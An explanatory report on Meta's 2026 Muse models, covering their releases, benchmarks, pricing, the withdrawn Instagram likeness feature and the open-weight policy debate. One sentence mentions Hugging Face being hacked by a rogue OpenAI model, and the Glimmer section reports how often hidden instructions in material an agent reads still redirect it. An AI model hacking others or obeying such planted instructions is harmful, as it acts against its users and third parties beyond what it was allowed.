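Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. Wang told Axios that coding and agent tasks "were priority areas for us" (*Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version*, 2026). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), the company trained the model to divide a task among subagents and to act as a subagent itself. Meta says it also trained the model to choose, when operating a computer, between clicking through a program and writing a script to do the job faster. The training also covered working inside several popular coding tools, which supply the model with files and let it run tests.

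The context window, the amount of material the model can consider at once, grew from about 262,000 tokens to a million. Meta trained the model to retrieve earlier details during long jobs and condense what it no longer needed in full.

The larger commercial change was the Meta Model API, the company's first paid access to its models. It opened as a public preview for developers in the United States, with a waiting list. Bloomberg had reported in December that Meta might sell access to a closed model, and the company was now doing so. It charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also from DeepLearning.AI, compares the output price with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

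Muse Spark 1.1 was cheap per task as well as per token, so it did not offset its low price by using many more tokens. Artificial Analysis measured its cost at $0.26 per task on the Intelligence Index. Of the models that scored at least as well, only GPT-5.6 Luna was cheaper, at $0.21.

It scored 51 on that index, one point less than the first Muse Spark had in April. The lower score doesn't mean the model got worse, because Artificial Analysis had changed the index, which now combined nine tests instead of ten. Rivals had also improved, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* placed the model a tier below the leaders. In blind votes on Arena's text ranking, it came sixth with 1,490 points, against 1,505 for Claude Fable 5. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 15-point gap means voters would prefer the higher-ranked model about 52% of the time.

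Muse Spark 1.1 now ranked in the middle of the field for coding, scoring 71.3 on the Coding Agent Index, also from Artificial Analysis, compared with 71.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna. It led MCP Atlas, a test of using software tools over many steps, with 88.1%. However, Meta's own comparisons left out the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) found that Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed both companies' flagships on one coding leaderboard.

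### Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3

The next update, Muse Spark 1.2, came out on 5 August with Muse Code, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal. Meta described the model as "a coding-focused update to Muse Spark 1.1" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Meta had greatly increased the computation used to train the model on coding tasks and had trained the model and the agent together. Part of the training data came from rejection sampling, in which a developer lets a model attempt a task many times and trains it only on the attempts that pass a check.

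Muse Spark 1.1 also helped train its successor. It generated difficult coding exercises and graded candidate solutions, and Meta used the results as training material (van Weelie, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*).

Meta kept the standard price and added a "contributor" tier for customers who let it train on their data, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. A job with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output would cost $2.10 at the standard price and $0.14 as a contributor. The contributor tier allowed 60 requests a minute, compared with 3,000 on the standard tier. Wang later said that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders had chosen it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

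That article reported the release of Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, at the same prices. The table shows Meta's own scores for the updates on two coding tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that a model performs by typing commands, and DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 long software engineering tasks.

| Version | Release | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 76.2% | 53.0% |
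| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 82.9% | 59.3%, later 55.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | 88.8% | 75.4% |

The two figures for version 1.2 come from different Meta publications. In August Meta tested it inside Muse Code and reported 59.3%, second to Claude Opus 5. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, a later page for developers, lists the same model at 55.0%. Van Weelie had warned that a model trained together with one coding agent would probably do worse in a generic one. The score may have dropped because the test software changed. If so, most of the August gain over version 1.1 depended on Muse Code.

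Independent scores for 1.2 were uneven. OpenRouter's *Muse Spark 1.2* lists results from the tester Vals AI, including 86.6% on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, but only 6.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Meta also published a demonstration in which the model worked for up to 24 hours, making more than 1,000 tool calls, to speed up the small programs that run AI calculations on graphics chips. In April, Meta had said that Muse Spark could not do such long, unattended work well.

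By September, according to Meta's figures, version 1.3 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench and slightly outperformed both Sol and Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE. Meta ran 1.3 at a higher reasoning setting than 1.2, so some of the improvement came from longer thinking. Even so, Meta appears to have achieved Wang's aim of a model that was good at programming about five months after Avocado's release. The weights of all these versions remained closed, and DataNorth's *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.3* reported that Meta still planned an open release later.

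### Whether the updates share Avocado's pretraining base

If Avocado was the name of a pretrained base, the later versions might be based on it too. Meta has not said whether it pretrained a new model for any of them. The company's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) comes closest, calling version 1.1 "a model built on Muse Spark 1.0". That could mean Meta trained the same weights further, but companies also use such language for a new model made with the same methods.

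The changes Meta described suggest that the releases share the same base weights. Practice with tools, subagents and coding exercises is part of post-training, and a longer context window needs some additional training but not a new base. The releases were also only four to thirteen weeks apart, and in July a much larger model, Watermelon, was still in training. Axios distinguished Watermelon from version 1.1 and did not consider 1.1 the big leap Meta was hoping for.

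The evaluation report also contains some evidence that version 1.1 is the result of new post-training on the old base. Between the first version and 1.1, scores hardly changed on tests of factual knowledge, which comes mostly from pretraining. They rose from 88.4% to 89.0% on one set of biology questions and from 85.6% to 87.0% on a set of chemistry questions. On Cybench, a series of hacking exercises that a model must carry out step by step, the score rose from 65.4% to 92.9%. This evidence is weak, though, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which certainly have different bases, score within a few points of Muse Spark on the same knowledge tests.

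Version 1.1 probably shares the April model's base, and 1.2 probably does too, since Meta presented it as a coding update to 1.1. The evidence that 1.3 does is weaker. Its score on finding details in very long texts rose from 55.5% to 98.1%, a larger change than the earlier updates brought, and Meta did not describe its pretraining.

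## Mango is released as Muse Image and Muse Video

Meta launched Muse Image, which makes and edits still pictures, on 7 July 2026. The same day it showed sample clips from Muse Video, which generates video with sound, but it didn't let the public use that model. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Mango was expected in the first half of 2026, so Muse Image was a week late and Muse Video was later still. Meta itself had never announced that target.

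People could use Muse Image in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, in Instagram Stories in the United States, and on WhatsApp in a few countries, according to Meta's technical post *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026). Meta's post for the general public, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), adds that everyday use was free, subscribers could make more pictures, and advertisers would get access within weeks.

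Until then, Meta AI had relied on outside companies, including Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, to generate images. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Meta now intended to generate them itself. Muse Image was the first image generator from Wang's lab. Quartz wrongly called it the first that Meta had built in-house, but Meta had announced one called Emu in 2023. Jiahui Yu led the team that built Muse Image, according to *余家辉交卷！Meta MSL连发图像/视频模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

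### How we know these were Mango

Neither of Meta's launch posts uses the codename Mango. The best evidence that Muse Image originally had that name is CNBC's reporting, which Quartz cites. Quartz doesn't apply the name to Muse Video.

The case that Muse Video is Mango depends on press reports from December. Ammon News' *Meta is developing a new image and video model*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's story, describes Mango as a single model for images and video. Meta released two models instead, but it says it built Muse Video on the same pretraining base as Muse Image. Mango may have been the name of that base, or of the whole project. The link to Mango is therefore firm for Muse Image and probable for Muse Video.

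Meta has not said whether the two models also share a base with Muse Spark. According to the technical post, Muse Image uses text tokens to reason and visual tokens to draw, so its training must have covered language as well as pictures. The post gives no parameter counts and doesn't describe the architecture.

### How Muse Image handles a request

Muse Image works more like a coding agent than like the many image generators that turn a prompt directly into a picture. It plans, uses tools and looks at its own results before it delivers anything. Meta published the progress notes for several requests, including one for a scene in the style of a Korean comic, in which a young woman at a machine-learning conference scans the QR code on a poster.

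QR codes are hard for a model that only generates plausible images. The smallest standard code is a grid of 21 by 21 squares. About half of them carry the encoded data, which a scanner reads in groups of eight. The built-in error correction can repair at most about 30% of the groups. If a model drew each square correctly 90% of the time, the result would look convincing, but only 43% of the groups would be intact (0.9^8) and the code would not scan.

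After planning the composition, Muse Image avoided the problem by writing and running a program that produced a valid QR code for meta.ai. It opened the file to check that the code scanned, then drew the scene using the file as a reference. In the first draft, the woman was looking at the poster when she should have been looking at her phone, so the model changed her pose and expression and kept the style, background and QR code.

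The notes mention a scan test for the original file but not for the finished picture, where redrawing could have damaged the code. 量子位 wrote that the model's QR codes work but did not describe a test.

This request needed no information from the web, but a request for an infographic about how the Moon formed did. Muse Image searched for facts and scientific diagrams about the giant impact hypothesis, the theory that the Moon formed from the debris of a collision between the early Earth and another body. It planned six panels, then wrote a long, exact prompt for "the image generator", including the text of every label. Part of the improvement over older systems may be that the software writes a much better prompt than most users would.

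It is unclear which model does that writing. The technical post says that Muse Image itself learned to search and write code, while the post for the public says that it plans "by pairing up with Muse Spark". Deutscher (2026) reports in *Meta launches image generation model with coding, search capabilities* that Muse Spark takes over when a job needs more programming than Muse Image can manage. In one of Meta's examples, the system drew a user's cat at several ages and built the pictures into a puzzle game on a single web page. The answer matters for any future open release, because without Muse Spark, Muse Image might do much less than the product in Meta's apps.

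### Why the model corrects its own drafts

Meta says it did not design the self-correction. During reinforcement learning, some of the model's attempts would have included checking the draft, at first more or less by chance. Those attempts produced better pictures and earned more reward, so the model began to check its drafts more often.

To correct a draft, the model edits the affected part if a small detail is wrong and starts again if much of the picture is wrong. For factual errors, it may use a tool. In one published example, it had drawn a magazine page with the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers but had left out the division sign. It detected the omission and corrected the formula to n(n + 1) / 2.

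"Emerged" is a fair word for this, within limits. The reward had something to strengthen only because Meta had already built a model that could look at pictures, edit them and keep working after a first draft. The post doesn't explain how Meta scored the pictures. It reports that people or graders preferred the results with self-correction on, but this comes from an internal Meta comparison.

Checking and redrawing take extra computation. A simpler way to use that computation is best-of-N, in which a model generates several pictures for the same prompt and keeps the best. Deutscher notes that many image generators work this way. Meta found that best-of-N improved quality at first but soon stopped helping much, while using the same amount of computation for reasoning improved quality considerably more.

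If a poster has ten details that must all be right, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time independently of the others, the whole poster will be right about 11% of the time.

| Method | Chance that all ten details are right |
|---|---|
| One draft | 11% |
| Best of eight drafts | 60% |
| One draft and one round of corrections | 66% |
| One draft and two rounds of corrections | 92% |

Best-of-N generates every draft from scratch, so a picture with nine good details and one bad one is discarded, while a correction keeps the nine and retries only the bad one. The figures are calculated as if the model detects every mistake and fixes it without spoiling anything else, which is optimistic, and as if best-of-N always picks the right draft when there is one.

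Best-of-N also cannot fix a fault that all the drafts share. A model with no information about last week's election will get it wrong in all eight drafts, but one web search may solve the problem. This is probably why Meta found that reasoning and tools helped more together than separately.

The model's rating in Meta's internal preference tests rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation it used per picture, whether the tokens were for text or images. The improvement depends on the amount of computation per request, though Deutscher describes it as a benefit of adding hardware.

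### What the Arena rankings measure

Meta compared its models with competitors using rankings from Arena, the voting site where Llama 4 had embarrassed the company a year earlier. As of 5 July, Muse Image ranked second for making images from text, for editing a single image, and for editing with several images as input. Muse Video ranked third for making video from text. According to 量子位, the image model was behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and ahead of Google's Nano Banana, and the video model was behind Google's Gemini Omni Flash and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Quartz attributed similar image rankings to Meta's internal benchmark data, but the rankings in Meta's post come from Arena's voters.

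These blind votes by outsiders are better evidence than Meta's internal tests, but they only measure which result people prefer. Voters may notice how well a picture fits the prompt, but they don't have to check the numbers in a chart or scan a QR code before voting. The things Muse Image's tools do best may therefore count for less on Arena than colour and composition.

The rankings also date from two days before the launch, so Arena's users voted on the models before the public could use them in Meta's apps. The post doesn't address whether Meta released exactly the versions it had entered, which would be useful to know after Llama 4. It also omits how much reasoning Muse Image was allowed on Arena, which could affect its rating a good deal.

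Meta acknowledged that Muse Video has "current performance gaps" in matching sound to picture and in showing fast motion in a physically accurate way. Both gaps are serious, because the model produces its own sound and many of the clips people want to make involve sport or dancing. Viewers notice at once when a speaker's lips and voice are out of sync.

The sample prompts suggest other difficulties. One asks for a mother duck with exactly five ducklings and tells the model never to add, remove or duplicate any of them, probably because the writer had seen a duckling disappear from a generated video. That prompt and one about a juggler each ask for a single continuous moment of about ten seconds, which is long enough for an advertisement or a joke but not for much of a story.

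### The Instagram feature and its withdrawal

At launch, Muse Image let users type @ and the name of any adult's public Instagram account to have Meta AI use that person's photos as references for a new picture. This feature attracted more attention than the model's rankings. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify people when someone used their photos this way. Account holders who objected had to find the setting and opt out.

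The feature quickly drew objections. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy. CAA, one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, demanded that Meta ask for consent first and let artists set their own terms. On Thursday 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. The independent Australian MP Allegra Spender publicly opted out, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026).

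Meta first pointed to its safeguards, which it said were designed to prevent violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. This didn't answer the main complaint, because CAA wanted people to decide whether anyone could use their likeness at all, even in a harmless picture. Wang told Axios that the company was "being thoughtful" about what to do next.

Meta removed the feature on Friday afternoon, three days after the launch. It announced the removal in an update to the launch post, as PPC Land noted, and conceded that the feature had "missed the mark".

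Meta withdrew only a feature of Muse Image, but some headlines gave the impression that it had withdrawn the whole model. One example is the page title *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026). AdNews also wrote that Meta had pulled "a product enhancement, Muse Image". The law firm CMS made a similar mistake in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), where it introduced Muse Image as a tool and then wrote that Meta was discontinuing "the feature". Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's Reuters report, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, correctly said that Meta had withdrawn a feature, as did Moon's *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images* (2026). Meta's updated post still described Muse Image as available, and the company later began selling access to it.

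CMS also wrote that the concerns were about using public posts to train an image generator. The withdrawn feature instead supplied a person's photos to an already trained model for one request, which doesn't change the model. Meta did not mention training in its statement, so the withdrawal did not clarify which photos the company trains on.

Muse Image also continued to accept photos that users uploaded. Someone who wanted to make a picture of a stranger could presumably still save a photo from a public account and upload it, subject to Meta's safeguards. Meta removed a very easy way of doing this, which it had switched on by default for every adult with a public account.

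### Watermarks

Meta also adds an invisible watermark, called Content Seal, to pictures made with Muse Image in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. Such a watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the image that software can detect. Meta says Content Seal remains detectable after cropping, compression, resizing or screenshots. The company previewed a tool for checking images and planned to extend the system to video.

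The Next Web's *Meta debuts Muse Image, its first AI image model* reported that all Muse Image pictures would have the watermark, but Meta had named only its own app and website. Meta's post gives no error rates for the detector. The detector could only identify pictures from Meta's systems, so a negative result would not show that a photo is real.

Open weights would make both safeguards harder to maintain. Meta could change how Muse Image worked for all users within three days because the model ran on Meta's servers. People with their own copy of an image model can often remove the watermark, or train the model further until it stops adding one.

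### What has happened to the media models since July

Meta began selling Muse Image to developers over the summer. By 22 September, Meta's developer site offered it through the Meta Model API at $0.01 an image. Runware, which provides access to other companies' models, lists web search, image search and a tool for running code as part of its version of Muse Image. All three are on by default and included in the price.

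Muse Video's progress is harder to follow. In July Meta said it was coming "soon" to creators and to Meta AI, and The Next Web expected it within months, but Meta's developer site did not list it in September. The best sign that video generation has reached the public is a Tom's Guide headline, *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*, which was online by 5 November and promised the same for Instagram Stories. It is weak evidence that Muse Video itself came out, because it doesn't name the model.

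Meta has since referred to a "next-generation unified media generation model", which could be a successor to Muse Image and Muse Video. It sounds like one model for both pictures and video, but it is unclear how it differs from the current two, which already share a base, or whether Meta has released it.

Both media models appear to have stayed closed. In September, the only Muse model that Meta's developer site described as open-weight was Muse Glimmer, a small model for agents that run on a user's own device. Muse Spark Open, the open model that followed in October, was a version of the language model. Axios's sources had not mentioned images or video in April, so keeping Mango closed was consistent with the plan they described.

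## Muse Glimmer, a small open model

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters that accepts text and images and produces text. It was Meta's first open-weight language model since Llama 4, sixteen months earlier. Meta designed it to run agents on a personal computer, with or without an internet connection. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, a calendar or a command line.

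Glimmer is a single model that Meta offers in several file formats, and only an expensive laptop could run it well, but *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a group of models for laptops.

### What the Apache 2.0 licence permits

Apache 2.0 is a widely used open source licence. *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* (van Weelie, 2026) explains that it permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also grants patent rights, which users lose if they sue over patents in the licensed work.

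Muse Glimmer's licence drops Llama's special conditions on very large companies, product names and developers in the European Union. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean" licence after the "janky" ones Meta had used for Llama.

Glimmer has an open-source licence but is not fully open source. Amanda Brock, head of the British industry group OpenUK, pointed out that Meta had released the weights but not the training data, code or other components (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). Glimmer would therefore not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI systems.

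### Why one graphics card is enough

A graphics card runs a model quickly only if the model's weights fit in the card's own memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report from October, lists 27.8 billion parameters for the text model and 1.8 billion for the image processor.

| Bits per parameter | Text model only | With the image encoder |
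|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.7 GB | 59.3 GB |
| 8 | 27.8 GB | 29.6 GB |
| 4 | 13.9 GB | 14.8 GB |

High-end consumer graphics cards have 24 or 32 GB of memory. At 16 bits the model needs a data-centre card, such as the 80 GB H100 that Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives as the practical minimum. At 8 bits it would barely fit on a 32 GB card. At 4 bits it fits with room to spare.

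Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. This rounds the numbers, which can make the model less accurate, so Meta kept the more sensitive parts at higher precision. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the compressed versions, lists the two text files at 16.8 and 19.7 GB. That is about 4.8 and 5.7 bits per parameter, more than Meta's phrase "approximately 4-bit" suggests. In the larger file, only 51 of the 418 groups of weights use the 4-bit format.

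The loss of quality was small. Across 15 benchmarks, Meta measured an average accuracy of 75.7% at 16 bits, 75.6% for the larger file and 74.8% for the smaller one.

A model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Glimmer stores about 1,024 bytes per token in each of its 52 layers, but 39 of those layers keep only the latest 2,048 tokens. A full context of 131,072 tokens therefore takes about 1.8 GB, instead of the 7 GB it would take if every layer kept every token. With the smaller text file, the image encoder (1.4 GB when compressed) and an optional "drafter" (1.6 GB), the total is 21.6 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card. With the larger text file, the total is 24.5 GB, which requires the 32 GB card.

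The drafter is a small model that speeds up generation by predicting a block of upcoming tokens. Glimmer checks them all at once and corrects the first mistake. This saves time because each pass requires reading billions of weights from memory, whether it produces one token or checks several. Meta measured an increase from 75 to 233 tokens a second on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and from 24 to 38 on an Apple M4 Max laptop.

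Meta also decided against making Glimmer a mixture of experts like Llama 4 because the card's memory would have to hold every expert. It trained series of small test models, some mixtures of experts and some dense, meaning that every token uses all the parameters. From the results, Meta projected that among models that fit in 32 GB, dense ones would use training computation two to two and a half times as efficiently.

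### How Muse Spark taught Glimmer

Meta used distillation from the start of Glimmer's training, with Muse Spark as the teacher. Glimmer, the student, learned to match the probabilities that Spark gave to the possible next tokens. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6% and everything else 4%. The student learns that "Canberra" is right and also that "Sydney" is a far more plausible mistake than "purple".

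The student's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible tokens, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. If the student gave Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and the rest 10%, its error would be about 0.23. The error would be zero if its probabilities matched the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this error over trillions of tokens.

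While pretraining Muse Spark, Meta recorded the model's scores for the 256 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 202,000. Glimmer learned only from these scores for the first 95% of its pretraining. For the last 5% it learned from the actual next tokens, because scores limited to 256 tokens give a distorted picture of rare ones. Maverick, by contrast, had learned from its teacher's scores and the actual next tokens at the same time. According to Meta's launch post, which IT-Online reproduced, Glimmer's mix of training data was similar to Muse Spark's.

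Meta continued to use Muse Spark as Glimmer's teacher in post-training. It first trained Glimmer on Muse Spark's successful attempts at tasks, taken from Muse Spark's own reinforcement learning. Glimmer then attempted tasks itself while Muse Spark assessed each token it chose, a method called on-policy distillation. This stage gave Glimmer practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which a model can't learn by only copying good examples. Meta finished with reinforcement learning, and found that the combination worked better than reinforcement learning alone for a model of this size.

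Glimmer is therefore a separate model with its own architecture, weights and pretraining base, rather than a cut-down version of Avocado. It was also a large project. In its design tests, Meta assumed 550 training tokens per parameter, or about 15 trillion tokens for the text model. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to roughly 2.6 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than the estimate for Maverick.

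Glimmer counts as one of the "versions" that Axios's sources had in mind only if the word is read loosely. It learned mostly from Muse Spark, but Meta gave it a different name and announced separately that it would open Muse Spark, so "Avocado's student" describes Glimmer better than "a reduced version of Avocado". If the teacher was the base behind the April release, Meta was already saving material for a student before Axios published its story, though that doesn't prove Meta had decided to open the student's weights.

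### Results against models of similar size

Meta compared Glimmer with two open models, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows some of the results. Higher scores are better, except in the last row.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas (using software tools) | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 74.6 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
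| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Siren AgentDojo (successful attacks) | 28.4 | 25.6 | 40.3 |

Muse Glimmer beat Gemma on 19 of the 22 capability tests on the model card and Qwen on 12, losing to Qwen on the other 10. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* concluded that Glimmer outperformed both rivals, which is nearly true of Gemma, but the results against Qwen were close. Glimmer was better than Qwen at calling tools and finding things in long texts, while Qwen was better at operating a desktop or a terminal, which local agents also do. Raschka noted in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that both rivals could handle twice as much text at once.

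The last row matters to anyone who wants to give an agent access to their email. It measures how often an agent does something its user didn't ask for because of instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a message from a stranger. Meta trained Glimmer to resist these attacks, but more than a quarter still succeeded.

Glimmer's competitive position soon got worse. A week after Glimmer's release, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reported on a new, slightly smaller Qwen model. It scored one point higher than Muse Spark 1.1, a much more expensive closed model, had in July. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks Glimmer below the new Qwen model even when Qwen runs at its lowest reasoning setting.

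Glimmer did poorly at ordinary conversation, which was never its purpose. On 22 October it was 125th in Arena's text ranking, with a score of about 1,425, according to LLM Reference's *Muse Glimmer* (2026).

### Zuckerberg's case for American open models

The strongest open models that summer were Chinese. Reuters named Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivals to the top American systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their leading models closed. Some people in Washington wanted to restrict open models, and on 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter asking the government not to restrict them prematurely. According to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry rallies around open models. Is it more than talk?*, the number of signatories doubled to 50 within a day and came to include OpenAI and Google.

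In *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay that Meta published on the same day as Glimmer, Zuckerberg argues that advanced AI is safest when many people have it, because they can keep one another in check. For example, he thinks that the only person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but that the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

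He concludes that American open models should be "the best globally". He opposes restricting access to foreign models, which he says would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power in fewer companies. He would rather remove obstacles for American developers, who he says face many more restrictions on training data than foreign competitors. He doesn't list these restrictions, but he says developers should be free to distil other models, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

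This last proposal is the most contentious. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. Freer distillation would help Meta learn from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would also help DeepSeek. Elsewhere in his essay, Zuckerberg supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign labs. Meta didn't need a policy change to distil Glimmer, because it owned the teacher model.

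His argument about the balance of power also supports cheap access more directly than open weights. Billions of people could use a superintelligent lawyer in a closed app. Open weights matter when the owner of a closed model won't let people use it for something they need. Zuckerberg has a good example in Hugging Face, which was hacked by a rogue OpenAI model. According to Reuters, Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

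Biological weapons are a harder case for him. He admits there is little precedent and says developers should change their strategy if harmful examples appear. A company can do that with a closed model, but the July letter, in the copy published by Microsoft (2026), concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". The letter also argues that defenders need capable models.

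### What critics and competitors answered

Anthropic had not signed the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position three days later. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Amodei was worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments overtaking the United States, and he called for action against "industrial-scale distillation operations". His statement came two weeks before Zuckerberg's essay, but it is the clearest statement of the opposing view from a competitor. Both men thought there should be no ban, but they disagreed about distillation.

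OpenAI and Google had signed, but Siegler repeated his point from April that they released only weaker models openly, and later than their closed ones. Glimmer was also weaker than Meta's closed models and came out later.

Others doubted Zuckerberg's motives. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the future he envisions as "primarily good for Meta". Constellation Research's analyst suspected he wanted to be part of the conversation, but also saw a sound business reason for the strategy. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can give models away and pressure companies that depend on selling them.

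Aguirre, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026), raised a more basic objection, saying that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment". He wanted governments to pause advanced AI development and favoured controllable tools. On this view, distributing superintelligence widely doesn't remove the danger, which comes from building it at all.

### The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2

Along with Glimmer, Meta announced that it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which was five days old and the most advanced model Meta had on the market. This went further than the plan Axios described in April, when Wang indicated that some of the largest models would stay proprietary.

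The timing was vague. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would come "in the next few weeks", and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) said "in the coming weeks". Van Weelie wrote that Meta had given no date. In his essay, Zuckerberg doesn't mention Muse Spark 1.2 and says only that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon".

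The reports also differed on what Meta would release. Reuters and Nolan wrote that Meta would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which suggests the model customers were already using. eWeek wrote of "a version" of Muse Spark, and Constellation Research reported Wang as saying that 1.2 would have an open-weight version. Either wording would leave Meta free to change the model before releasing it. Meta released the open model in October as Muse Spark Open.

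## Muse Spark Open, the downloadable version of the language model

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, about six months after the first closed Muse Spark and nine weeks after promising to open version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It can take in a million tokens of text, images, audio or video at once, and it produces text. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends it for coding and for long, multi-step tasks.

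Developers can download the weights from Hugging Face or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hugging Face users have to accept the licence first, according to the search-software company Mixpeek. Few users own a computer that could run a model this large, but they can also buy access from seven outside companies that Meta named.

A day after the release, ModelIndex's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five of those companies, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Meta charged the same prices for the closed version 1.2. Companies that host the same open model usually try to undercut each other. These five may have agreed terms with Meta or copied its price on the first day. Meta's contributor tier was far cheaper for customers who let the company train on their data.

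### Which closed version it came from

*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026), which Meta engineers wrote for the website of the PyTorch programming library, describes the open model as version 1.2, the closed model released in August, with additional safety training. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, also gives 1.2 as the starting point. The text of Meta's own announcement, published the same day as the PyTorch post, doesn't say which closed version the open model came from, but the file name of its illustration includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights".

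At the time, many observers suspected that the open model was a version of Muse Spark 1.3 that safety training had damaged, since 1.3 had been out for six weeks and had better scores. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thought 1.2 was much more likely, because Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to open it.

Meta doesn't appear to have removed anything from the model. The context window is as long as the closed model's, and the PyTorch post lists the same kinds of agent skills, including web browsing, operating a computer and directing subagents. Meta also added a training step, although SiliconANGLE had guessed in April that it might skip some. Meta never published the size of the closed 1.2, so outsiders can't compare the two models' parameter counts. But Muse Spark Open has the same base model as the closed 1.3, according to the PyTorch post,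 so a cut seems unlikely.

Meta did not release the protective software it uses around the model in its own services. The model card, which Lambert quotes, recommends that anyone who deploys Muse Spark Open add their own guardrails.

The extra training may have reduced performance somewhat. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of command-line tasks, Meta reported 76.4% for the open model and 82.9% for the closed 1.2, a difference of about six tasks out of 89. The open model was about level with Muse Spark 1.1, which scored 76.2%. But Meta may not have tested the open and closed models in the same software, and 1.2's score on another coding test varied by about four points between Meta's publications.

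The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a better guide, because a single outside tester evaluates all the models. Lambert puts the open model one point below version 1.2 on that index. If he is right, the open version is nearly as good as the model Meta was selling in August.

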